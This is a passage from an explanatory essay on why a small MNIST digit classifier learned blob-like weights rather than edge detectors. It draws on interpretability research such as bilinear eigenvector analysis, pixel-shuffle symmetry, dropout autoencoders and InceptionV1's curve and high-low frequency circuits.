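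Gilboa and Gur-Ari found no sign that the wide layer contained about 20 readable neurons and some 2,000 spare ones. The activations were not sparse, meaning that the network did not leave most neurons inactive for any given image, and no small set of neurons responded to digit-like images. Because MNIST is so easy, they also applied the method to the raw pixels to check whether the clear pictures came from the digits themselves. The results were less readable than those from the trained networks.

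Gilboa and Gur-Ari then ran a test that doesn't rely on looking at pictures. They trained fully connected networks to predict how far a digit had moved sideways, froze the hidden layers, and retrained only the output layer to identify the digit. The networks had about the same number of parameters, because the narrow ones had more layers, and all did about equally well on the first task. On the second, the wide networks did much better. Gilboa and Gur-Ari think some of the difference arose because a layer with fewer neurons than the image has pixels can lose information simply by being narrow. But the wide layers had clearly kept information about the digit's identity that the first task did not require.

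For claim 1, the narrow network is the better comparison with Sanderson's, which has 16 neurons per hidden layer. Single neurons in the narrow network were interpretable, but they appeared to respond to digits rather than to loops or lines. These results cover only the last hidden layer, so they don't show whether the convolutional layers before it detect edges.

### A network whose weights can be read as images

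Weight grids only work for the first hidden layer because a sigmoid comes between each set of weights and the next. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) removed this obstacle by changing the neurons in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Their method can't be applied to Sanderson's network, which has a different architecture. But their network learns from the same digits, and they can work out exactly how its weights produce each score.

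The method starts from the bilinear layer, in which each neuron has two lists of weights, p and q. The neuron takes a weighted sum with each list and multiplies the two results:

a = (p·x)(q·x)

There is no sigmoid or ReLU, and the digit networks had no biases. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of these products. Multiplied out, the score contains only terms in which an input is multiplied by another input or by itself, each with its own coefficient. This is a quadratic form, written xᵀQx, where Q is a square table with one number for every pair of inputs. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, Q can always be made symmetric without changing the score.

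A theorem of linear algebra, the spectral theorem, then splits the score into separate squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each e is an eigenvector, a list with one weight per input. Its eigenvalue λ sets how much a match with that list counts for the digit, or against it if λ is negative. The terms don't interact, so a person can study them one at a time, and they add up to exactly the network's score.

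Two pixels are enough for an example. If a neuron multiplies x₁ by x₂, its output splits into two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The positive square comes from a pattern that gives both pixels the same sign, and the negative square from a pattern that gives them opposite signs. If both pixels are bright, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If only one is bright, it is ¼ − ¼ = 0.

The digit network's first layer converts the pixels into several hundred plain weighted sums, and Pearce and colleagues trace each eigenvector back through this layer to draw it as an image. The colours in these images have a different meaning from those in Sanderson's grids. Because of the square, ink matching only the positive area has the same effect as ink matching only the negative area, and ink matching both cancels out.

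The leading eigenvector for each digit shows either a curved segment typical of that digit or a prototype of the whole digit. For the 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to signs that the image is not a 5, such as a curve in the upper right where the flat stroke should be. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the same kind of network learned local edge detectors, such as those for the gap between trouser legs. This architecture can therefore learn edges, but on digits it learned mostly larger pieces. Pearce and colleagues call the digit patterns "edge-detectors for strokes", but a stroke that belongs to one particular digit is closer to what the layered picture calls a part.

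*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowers accuracy by less than 1 percent. The leading eigenvectors are also similar across training runs that start from different random weights. Their cosine similarity is 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. This is better evidence than any single set of weight grids because it shows that the patterns come from the digits and the training method rather than from one particular set of starting weights.

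Adding random noise to the training images makes the eigenvectors look more like digits and easier to read. It removes most of the large weights they otherwise have on rarely inked pixels near the border. In the earlier version, which also added noise between the layers, noise raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. The later paper's main text reports fewer important eigenvectors with noise, but the measurements in its appendix show more.

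Two experiments support this reading of the eigenvectors. The first used a puzzle from another researcher, in which a network had learned a hidden rule to answer "true" if an image resembled a certain 1 or its negative. The method recovered the image of that 1 from the weights alone. In the second, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to design faint overlays for the digit images. An overlay based on an eigenvector for 3 reduced accuracy far more than the same overlay with its pixels shuffled, and made the network answer 3 more often. For a network trained without noise, an overlay also worked when limited to border pixels that are inked in less than 1 percent of the images.

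The eigenvectors also show how a network can get an answer by elimination. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative patterns counted least against 5.

Even so, Pearce and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees each eigenvector a single meaning. In the earlier version, some eigenvectors for the digit 1 combine 1s with different slants. The images that most strongly activate the leading eigenvector for 1 are all 4s, and a negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle probably cancels out this response.

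Later work has tried to extend the approach. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers perform worse than standard ones in some settings and proposes a neuron that performs as well as the standard ones while keeping the readable structure. According to *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), the full table of interactions can become too large to write out for a deep network, so the analysis has to use one smaller table per layer.

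### What "not edges" means

The network classifies 96 percent of new images correctly, so "almost random" can't mean that it has merely memorized its training images and contains no order. Training bilinear networks on MNIST can produce the same strokes, curves and prototypes again and again, even though nobody labels these patterns. The patterns appear in eigenvectors, each of which combines contributions from many neurons, so they are hard to find in a single neuron's weights.

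Sanderson's network may contain the same strokes and curves, but this is an inference from a different architecture, and with only 16 neurons in its first hidden layer, it would have room for fewer of them. His grids show that this layer is not a set of edge detectors. Most likely, the layer has real structure that isn't divided into one part per neuron, so a blob in one grid has meaning only in combination with the other fifteen grids.

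## Why training did not produce edge detectors

Sanderson himself gives one reason in 3Blue1Brown's lesson on the trained network, which is that nothing in the training algorithm uses the fact that some pixels are next to others. An edge is a pattern in neighbouring pixels, so the algorithm doesn't favour weights that detect edges over any other arrangement of 784 weights.

### Shuffled pixels

A short proof makes the remark exact. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule. Write the shuffle as P, a table of zeros and ones that turns an image x into the shuffled image Px, and write Pᵀ for the table that undoes it. Let W be the table of weights into the first hidden layer, with one row per neuron. Replacing W by WPᵀ moves each weight to its pixel's new position, and every neuron then gets the same weighted sum from the shuffled image as it got from the original:

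(WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx

The later layers receive the same numbers, so the outputs are the same too.

Training preserves this match. The slope of the cost with respect to a weight is the neuron's error signal δ times the value of the pixel. The error signal is how fast the cost would rise if the neuron's weighted sum grew a little, and it is the same in both networks because everything after the weighted sum is the same. For one image, the table of slopes is δxᵀ in the original network and δ(Px)ᵀ = δxᵀPᵀ in the shuffled one. With a step size of η, the shuffled network moves to

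WPᵀ − ηδxᵀPᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Pᵀ

The right-hand side is the original network's new table of weights with its columns shuffled, so the match holds after this step and every later one. If the program draws all the starting weights independently from one distribution, shuffling them doesn't change how likely they are. Averaged over random starts, a fully connected network therefore learns shuffled digits just as well as ordinary ones.

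*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that the symmetry under shuffles also holds for Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent that adjust the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent and starting weights drawn from a bell curve, the symmetry extends to every rotation of the 784-dimensional space of images, in which each new "pixel" is a mixture of the old ones. Training then does not favor even single pixels over mixtures of pixels. Li and colleagues use this to construct a task with d inputs on which a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows with d², while a convolutional network needs only a fixed number.

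The proof covers the algorithm but not the data. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) confirms that nearby pixels in handwritten digits have consistently high correlations. Shuffling moves these pixels apart without changing their correlations. If training on ordinary digits produced stroke detectors, training on shuffled digits would produce the same detectors with their weights scattered over the grid. The symmetry therefore allows edge detectors, but any tendency to learn them has to come from the images and labels.

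Training on images can lead neurons to concentrate their weights in small regions. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons on synthetic 28 by 28 images, each a random pattern of patches with sharp boundaries. The two classes differed only in how quickly the pattern varied from place to place. The network classified more than 98 percent of the images correctly, and about half of its neurons developed weights near zero everywhere except in one small region. The other neurons' weights formed fine ripples across the whole image.

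Ingrosso and Goldt then made a second set of images with the same correlation between every pair of pixels but without the sharp boundaries. Accuracy was only slightly lower, yet no neuron became local. Neurons therefore become local because of relations among more than two pixels at a time, such as those that make a boundary sharp. Correlations between neighbouring pixels are not enough.

Digits have sharp boundaries, but the images and the task may both help explain why Sanderson's neurons did not become local. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives equations for how a single ReLU neuron becomes local early in training. Although pixels that take only two extreme values favour this most, and most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, the equations also assume that every position in the image is statistically alike, which is far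 from true of a centred digit with a blank border. The task also differs from Ingrosso and Goldt's, in which the two classes differ only in their fine texture. A 0 and a 1 differ in where the ink is, which a neuron with broad weights can measure. Ingrosso and Goldt write that fully connected networks do not develop this kind of local structure on ordinary image classification. Even a neuron that does become local may not be an edge detector, since it may respond to a spot instead.

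### Weights that never leave their random start

The speckle in the weight grids is partly left over from before training, because plain gradient descent never changes the weights on blank pixels. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are blank in all 70,000 MNIST images. In Sanderson's network, those pixels have 65 × 16 = 1,040 weights, or 8 percent of all the parameters.

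Combinations of weights can be stuck in the same way. If two pixels always had equal values, their weights into a neuron would always change by equal amounts, so training could alter the sum of the weights but not their difference. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of all such directions in weight space the "frozen subspace".

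Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which removes what remains of the starting values. If the fraction is 0.1 percent, a weight that training otherwise leaves unchanged falls to 0.7 percent of its starting value after 5,000 steps. *Minnorm training* (2018) tested a different method of shrinking weights on linear networks with too few examples to determine all the weights. The networks' error on new data had depended on the size of the starting weights, but with this method it no longer did.

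Weights on inked pixels do change, but the starting noise can still hide the learned pattern. In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015), Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues used MNIST to train an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input image, with 256 hidden neurons. The weight grids looked like noise when the starting weights had a typical size of about 0.036, but showed faint outlines of digits when that size was 0.001.

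Sanderson's lessons describe his starting weights only as random. If they came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a common choice in teaching code, training would have difficulty removing the initial noise. The squares of an image's 784 pixel values add up to about 89 on average, based on pixel statistics in *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits*. A neuron's initial weighted sum would then have a standard deviation of about √89, or 9.4, and around 60 percent of the sums would lie beyond ±5. The sigmoid's slope there is less than a thirtieth of its maximum, which makes the neuron's error signals small and its weights slow to change.

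Nityesh Agarwal's blog post *WTH does a neural network even learn?* describes the same problem. Sanderson's videos had prompted Agarwal to try assembling digits from the weight grids of a similar network. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the 30 grids looked like randomly placed blobs. The grids became much clearer when Agarwal divided the starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs (a factor of 28 for the pixels) and added a penalty on large weights. Agarwal made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

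When a network's starting weights are tiny, the data seem to determine most of what the network learns. *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) tracked the first-layer weights of such a network as it trained on MNIST and found that they moved along a smooth surface, apparently the same one for every random seed.

Leftover randomness thus explains well why Sanderson's grids look "almost random", but it poorly explains why they contain no edges, since Cogswell and colleagues' grids showed the outlines of digits rather than edges when the noise was small.

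### Sixteen neurons for 196 detectors

The first hidden layer has 16 neurons, too few to detect edges across the whole image. Placing detectors every four pixels gives a 7 by 7 grid of positions, and covering four orientations (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) at each position takes 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 detectors. Covering only the central 20 by 20 box, where the digits mostly lie, still takes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. Even four pixels is a wide spacing, given that the hand-made stroke detector lost almost all its activation when the stroke moved up by one row. Sixteen neurons could cover four orientations at only four places, and to leave no gaps, each detector would have to be so wide that it amounted to a blob.

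Agarwal makes a similar argument about loops. A loop in the upper half of the image suggests a 9 and one in the lower half suggests a 6, so the network would need a separate neuron for each position, and many more to cover the variety of shapes and places. Yet in Agarwal's tests, a network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons classified 93.4 percent of the test images correctly, one with five neurons 86.7 percent, and one with three neurons 58.8 percent. A layer far too small to contain a set of edge detectors can therefore still be enough to classify most of the images correctly.

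The count rules out one arrangement, in which sixteen neurons each detect one short edge and together cover the image. It would not explain why a larger layer lacked edge detectors. Cogswell and colleagues' autoencoder had 256 hidden neurons, enough for all 196, but they showed digit outlines. The wide layer in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's experiment had 2,048 neurons that could not be interpreted individually, although it was the network's last hidden layer, not its first.

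### Edges that are light on either side

Some edges are out of reach for a single neuron, whatever its training. Take two neighbouring pixels and call it an edge when one is bright and the other dark, no matter which. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need a weighted sum above some threshold t for both kinds of edge and below it for both kinds of uniform patch:

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Edge? | Requirement |
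|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ + b > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ + b > t |
| 0 | 0 | No | b < t |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ + b < t |

Adding the first two requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 2t, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 2t. No weights satisfy both inequalities. Two neurons, one for each direction, can meet all the requirements if a neuron in the next layer combines their outputs.

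Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the colour version of this problem. They generated 5 by 5 colour patches, half of them random noise and half of them diagonal edges whose two sides differed clearly, in either direction, in at least two of the three colour channels. After 1,000 rounds of training, a single neuron correctly classified 50 percent of the patches, which is chance. A small network with one 3 by 3 convolutional filter and an output layer reached 92 percent, and one with three filters reached 99.9 percent. A fully connected network would need several neurons to match one filter.

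Le and Kayal then looked for edge detectors in VGG-16, a network trained on photographs. The best neurons in its first two convolutional layers separated edges from noise at most 63 percent of the time. In the third layer, the best neuron for each edge angle did so 87 to 98 percent of the time. These figures are upper bounds, because they chose each neuron's threshold to suit the test images.

This limitation explains little about why Sanderson's network did not learn edge detectors. MNIST digits are always bright on a dark background, so a stroke detector never has to handle dark strokes on a bright background, and the hand-made detector works with a single neuron. One neuron could also detect the left side of a stroke, where dark changes to light, while another detects the right side. Many of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells similarly responded to only one direction of contrast. The limitation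 matters more for photographs, where an object may be darker or lighter than its background.

### Coarse cues and the "happy little local minimum"

The most likely explanation is that detecting edges would add little to the network's accuracy, since even the linear classifier gets most digits right. LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* lists a much more accurate classifier that also uses whole-image patterns. It describes each image by 40 numbers, one for each of the patterns along which the images vary most (the principal components), and combines these numbers with a quadratic formula. It misclassifies 3.3 percent of the test images, slightly fewer than Sanderson's network, without detecting edges or loops.

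Gradient descent also tends to find such broad patterns first. In the linear networks that Advani and Saxe solved exactly, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt/τ), where t is the training time, τ sets the overall pace and λ is how much the training images vary along that pattern. When the error along one pattern has fallen to 1 percent of its starting value, the error along a pattern with a tenth of the variation is still at 63 percent. Lufkin and colleagues note that the patterns with the most variation, the leading principal components, tend to span the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt saw a similar order in their nonlinear network, which at first learned only from correlations between pairs of pixels. Its neurons became local later, when it began to respond to more complex relations between pixels.

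By then, a digit network may have little error left to correct. With Sanderson's cost function, an output's error signal is proportional to its distance from the target times the slope of the sigmoid. The target for the right digit is 1, so an output of 0.5 gives a product of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, while an output of 0.95 gives 0.05 × 0.0475, which is about fifty times smaller. Images that the network already classifies well using broad patterns therefore cause almost no change in the weights.

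Sanderson explains that the network "found itself a happy little local minimum", a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the cost. The result does depend on the random start, but a minimum of this cost is neither isolated nor unique. The 1,040 weights on blank pixels have no effect on the training cost, so the cost is flat in at least 1,040 directions. Reordering the sixteen neurons within each hidden layer, along with their weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged, so every solution has (16!)², or about 4 × 10²⁶, equivalent copies. The network also may not have reached a minimum, because training can be stopped before the slope reaches zero.

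The phrase also suggests that the network missed a better solution made of edges. No result described here shows that such a solution exists for this network. The count of 196 detectors makes it doubtful for a layer of sixteen neurons, and the blobs may be a good use of those neurons.

### Networks that memorized random labels

A network can fit its training images without learning anything about shapes. At the end of 3Blue1Brown's lesson on gradient descent, Sanderson discusses this with Lisha Li, who did doctoral work in deep learning. They begin with an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2016) took a deep network that was good at recognizing images and trained it on shuffled labels, so that an image of a dog might be labeled "truck". The network was as accurate on the training images as it was when trained with correct labels, but it could do no better than chance on new images.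 With millions of weights, it could memorize the arbitrary labels.

Li then describes a reply by Arpit and colleagues (2017), who found that during training the error fell slowly and almost linearly with random labels, but dropped quickly after a short initial phase with correct ones. A network that only memorized would not be expected to learn the correct labels faster, so the difference is evidence that the network was using regularities in the images. Li also mentions an older theoretical result, from a much simplified model of a network, that training tends to reach local minima of about equal quality. If that carries over to real networks, which minimum training reaches makes little difference to accuracy.

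This work led to the view that a network's capacity to memorize does not determine what it will learn. Advani and Saxe accept that large networks can fit random labels, but argue that gradient descent from small starting weights learns simpler functions first, and so generalizes well when the data follow a consistent rule. Ingrosso and Goldt cite evidence of the same preference for simple functions in modern convolutional networks. A network can also learn the regularities first and memorize the exceptions later.

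Sanderson's network classifies new images accurately, so it cannot have relied on memorization alone. It would also have had little capacity to memorize, since storing random labels for 60,000 images takes about 199,000 bits, or 15 bits for each of its parameters. It must have learned regularities, but these need not be edges. In this research, "simple" means easy for gradient descent to learn, and a broad blob of ink can be simpler in that sense than a short edge.

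### Fully connected networks that did learn strokes

Full connection alone does not prevent a network from learning local features. Geoffrey Hinton's lecture slide *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, from the University of Toronto, shows the weights of 100 hidden neurons in a generative model of handwritten 2s, a network that learns to produce images instead of classifying them. Every neuron is connected to every pixel, yet most of them learned local features. Adding together a subset of these features reconstructs any 2 very accurately.

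The difference in task is a plausible reason. A classifier does not need the exact path of a stroke as long as the right output is highest, whereas a network that has to reproduce the image is penalized for every misplaced pixel. Small pieces that such a network can add in different combinations are a flexible way to match many people's handwriting.

Reconstruction alone is not sufficient, however. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 hidden neurons. They used dropout in one, switching off a random half of its hidden neurons for each training example. Its neurons seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image, while no single neuron in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful. The two networks reconstructed new digits about equally well.

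Srivastava and colleagues attribute the difference to how neurons depend on one another. In ordinary training, one neuron can compensate for another's errors, so a pattern may make sense only in combination with the rest. Dropout makes the other neurons unreliable, which favours patterns that are useful on their own. Dropout also left most neurons inactive for any given image, although nothing in the cost function encouraged this.

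This comparison is better evidence than Hinton's slide because the two autoencoders had the same wiring, data and task. Cogswell and colleagues' finding about starting weights complicates it, since some of the noise in the network without dropout probably came from its random starting weights. But with smaller starting weights, that network still showed faint outlines of digits rather than strokes and spots.

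The effect of dropout also depends on the type of network. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with restricted Boltzmann machines, which are generative models with one hidden layer. Without dropout, these machines learned sharp, stroke-like features, and dropout made the features coarser. However, Lufkin and colleagues describe these machines as tending to learn weights that span the whole input, so the choice of images and training settings probably matters too.

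None of these networks learned from digit labels, so they don't support claim 4 as worded, which is about training a classifier. But they do show that full connection can't be the whole explanation for Sanderson's result. The same wiring can produce strokes, digit outlines or apparent noise, depending on the task, the size of the starting weights and what the training procedure discourages.

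## Image networks in which the picture partly holds

Convolutional networks trained on photographs do learn edge detectors, although nobody designs them in. They avoid some of the digit network's obstacles. They reuse their weights at every position, so a few dozen edge detectors can cover the whole image. Photographs also make shortcuts less effective. ImageNet, a standard collection, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and its objects vary in position, size and colour. Whole-image templates are enough for most MNIST digits but do badly on such varied images.

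### Pictures of what the layers respond to

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. Its first layer has 96 sets of weights, each for a window of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. When the sets are printed as pictures, like the digit network's weight grids, many show light and dark stripes at one angle that fade towards the border. A set with this pattern, called a Gabor filter, responds to edges and stripes at that angle. Other sets show blobs of contrasting colours. Later networks trained on natural images learned Gabor filters in their first layer so often that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as widely accepted.

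In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a way to picture the later layers as well. They ran many photographs through a network similar to AlexNet and kept the nine that most strongly activated each neuron they examined. (Here and below, "neuron" means all the copies that share one set of weights, which researchers usually count as one.) For each photograph, they set the layer's other activations to zero and ran the computation backwards to the pixels, which gave an image of the pattern that produced the activation. In the second layer, these images showed corners and simple combinations of edges and colours. The third layer's images showed textures such as mesh, and those from the last two layers showed dog faces, birds' legs and whole objects such as keyboards.

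These images spread the layered picture, but the method can miss a good deal. The nine photographs that activate a neuron most strongly don't show what activates it moderately, so a neuron that also responds to car fronts could be mistaken for a dog-face detector. The backward computation also reuses a record of where each pooling step found its maximum in each photograph, so some of the structure in the resulting image comes from the photograph and not from the neuron. The images also don't show how one layer's features contribute to the next layer's, which is the subject of claim 3.

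### Ten neurons that detect curves

Olah and colleagues studied the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their project examined what Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, call the "original narrative of deep learning", in which neurons build on earlier neurons. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. The project began with curves, which are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw for an experiment.

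Ten neurons in InceptionV1's fifth layer respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to arcs at a different angle. Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the first four in detail.

| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the neuron's activation | Curves every time, even when the program also rewarded variety |
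| Dataset examples | Collected the ImageNet images that activate the neuron | Clear curves at strong activations, flatter or tilted ones at weaker activations |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with different angles, radii and colours | Strong activation only near one angle, up to 24 standard deviations above average |
| Joint tuning | Rotated the images that activate one neuron | As one neuron's activation fell, the next neuron's rose |
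| Implementation | Read the weights from the previous layer | A recognizable method for detecting curves |
| Use | Read the weights into the next layer | Connections to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Rewriting by hand | Set all the weights themselves, using the same method | Responses close to those of the original neurons |

Feature visualization shows what causes a neuron to activate, because the program adds a pixel pattern only if it raises the activation. But it covers only extreme activations, a weakness it shares with Zeiler and Fergus's nine photographs. To check the rest of the range, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the ten neurons. Almost all of the strongest activations came from curves.

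However, the neuron is active in only 11 percent of cases, and then usually weakly, often for images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. *Curve Detectors* therefore weights each case by the size of the activation, so that one activation of 1,000 counts as much as ten of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's output. The researchers traced many of the remaining cases back through the weights and found faint curves that the labelling had missed. This finding is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the blind labels because the tracing relies on the network's own features to decide whether a curve is present.

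The neuron also responds to some straight edges at the right angle, and a barely visible change to a drawn curve can shift its activation by several standard deviations. It therefore only approximately meets claim 1, that a neuron is active for one nameable thing and inactive otherwise. Still, if it had a common second trigger, the tests would probably have revealed it. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of angles, which other neurons partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that picks out patterns spread over several neurons.

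### From edges to curves to circles

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. Neurons in the second layer combine Gabor filters with opposite signs, as in the solution to the two-pixel edge problem, so they respond to an edge whichever side is bright. The third layer has line detectors and very small curve detectors, the fourth has early curve detectors, and the fifth has the ten full curve detectors.

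The weights between the fourth and fifth layers are the clearest part of this circuit. Each pair of neurons has a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an early detector and a full detector respond to curves at the same angle, the large positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The full detector is therefore active when the early detector is active at successive points along the arc. If the two respond to curves facing opposite ways, the weights along the arc are negative.

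The negative weights probably explain a difference between the two layers. The early detectors respond weakly to curves facing the wrong way, and the full detectors don't. Suppose that an early detector has an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the reverse, that the arc has five positions, and that the weights are +1 from detectors facing the same way and −1 from those facing the opposite way. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

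| Curve in the image | From detectors facing the same way | From detectors facing the opposite way | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right way round | 5 × 1 = 5 | −5 × 0.3 = −1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reversed | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | −5 × 1 = −5 | −3.5 | 0 |

With the positive weights alone, the reversed curve would still give an activation of 1.5.

In the next layer, a circle detector combines the full detectors for curves at different angles, much as the hand-made ring neuron earlier combined four strokes. But shapes and objects begin to mix here. One neuron in the sixth layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves until the researchers examined the images that activate it, which showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

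The researchers tested their account by writing a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters, without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the resulting curve detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves and finds similar responses across a range of radii and angles, although the handmade version copes less well with colour and texture. This is the best evidence for claim 3, that the weights build later features out of earlier ones, because a wrong account would probably not have produced working detectors. It doesn't prove that the trained network uses only this method. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and the grids they print show the product of two successive sets of weights, ignoring a ReLU between them.

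### Dog heads and cars

ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. One circuit, which spans four layers, has separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right, with negative weights between the two sides. It then combines both into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Where a detector combines a head with a neck, the weights require the head to be on the correct side of the neck. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because training could have produced neurons that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some connections skip the left and right detectors and lead directly to the later head neurons.

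A "dog head" neuron might respond only to a snout or to a kind of fur found on heads. Olah raises this objection about one such neuron in his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, and answers it with feature visualization, which produced a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. He also reports an experiment in which removing the circuit's detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the kind of test needed to support claim 3, though the slides give no error rates.

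The car detector is the closest match to the popular account of parts and wholes. Windows raise its activation near the top of its field of view, wheels raise it near the bottom, and car bodies raise it too. The layered picture fails in the next layer, where InceptionV1 has no equally clean car detector. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and it has another neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

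### A feature nobody had predicted

Someone who expects to find curves and wheels may be too quick to see them, so an unexpected feature is a useful check on the method. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1's fourth layer that respond when one side of their window has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background activate these neurons strongly. Like the curve detectors, they together cover all angles.

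The network builds high-low detectors from two groups of neurons in the third layer. One group responds to fine texture at any angle, and the other responds to coarse texture. On one side of its window, each detector has positive weights from one group and negative weights from the other, and on the opposite side the signs are reversed. When the researchers drew test patterns, each group responded to the predicted frequencies, mostly regardless of angle.

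These neurons mainly help find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty fifth-layer neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries, and those eight also use edges and other cues such as changes of colour. This fits claim 2, that later features are arrangements of simpler ones, but the simpler features here include textures, so "edges, then parts" is too narrow a description even of this network.

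The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. Olah and colleagues also listed matching curve detectors in several networks, including some trained on photographs of places, but called their evidence for this recurrence anecdotal. They suggested that an even better test would be to find a feature in artificial networks that biologists later found in brains, and reported that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

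Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found a close parallel in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in mice, trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, and used it to generate sets of very different images that should all activate a given neuron. When shown to the same mice, these images produced about 75 percent of the response to the neuron's best image. Many neurons had a two-part window. One part responded to almost any piece of a fine texture, and the other responded to one fixed, coarser pattern. The match isn't exact, since the published account of the artificial detectors doesn't include this difference in tolerance for shifts. But because the images were tested on living neurons, the pattern probably didn't come only from the network used to find it.

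Ding and colleagues also had a map of connections from another mouse, so they could test the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had only proposed. As the proposal predicts, neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that supplied their input, but the effect was small. On the researchers' index of tolerance, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for nearby pairs without a connection, and they had only 19 supplying neurons to study.

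### Cat shapes with elephant skin

If a network detects curves and heads, one would expect it to recognize objects mainly by shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found otherwise in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make pictures with conflicting cues, for example a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks then had to choose among sixteen categories. The researchers counted only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

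shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in about 96 percent of these answers, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in about 22 percent.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge altered ResNet-50 to score each small patch of an image separately and then average the scores. The resulting network, BagNet, can't use the arrangement of the patches, because shuffling them wouldn't change the average. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five answers included the right category for 87.6 percent of the test images, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

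These results are serious evidence against a strong reading of the layered picture, in which the last layers assemble parts into whole objects. BagNet can detect an eye or part of a wheel, but it cannot check that a car's wheels are below its windows. Its accuracy shows that a network can classify ImageNet images well without learning how an object's parts are arranged. Ordinary networks may still use arrangement, as InceptionV1's car detector does.

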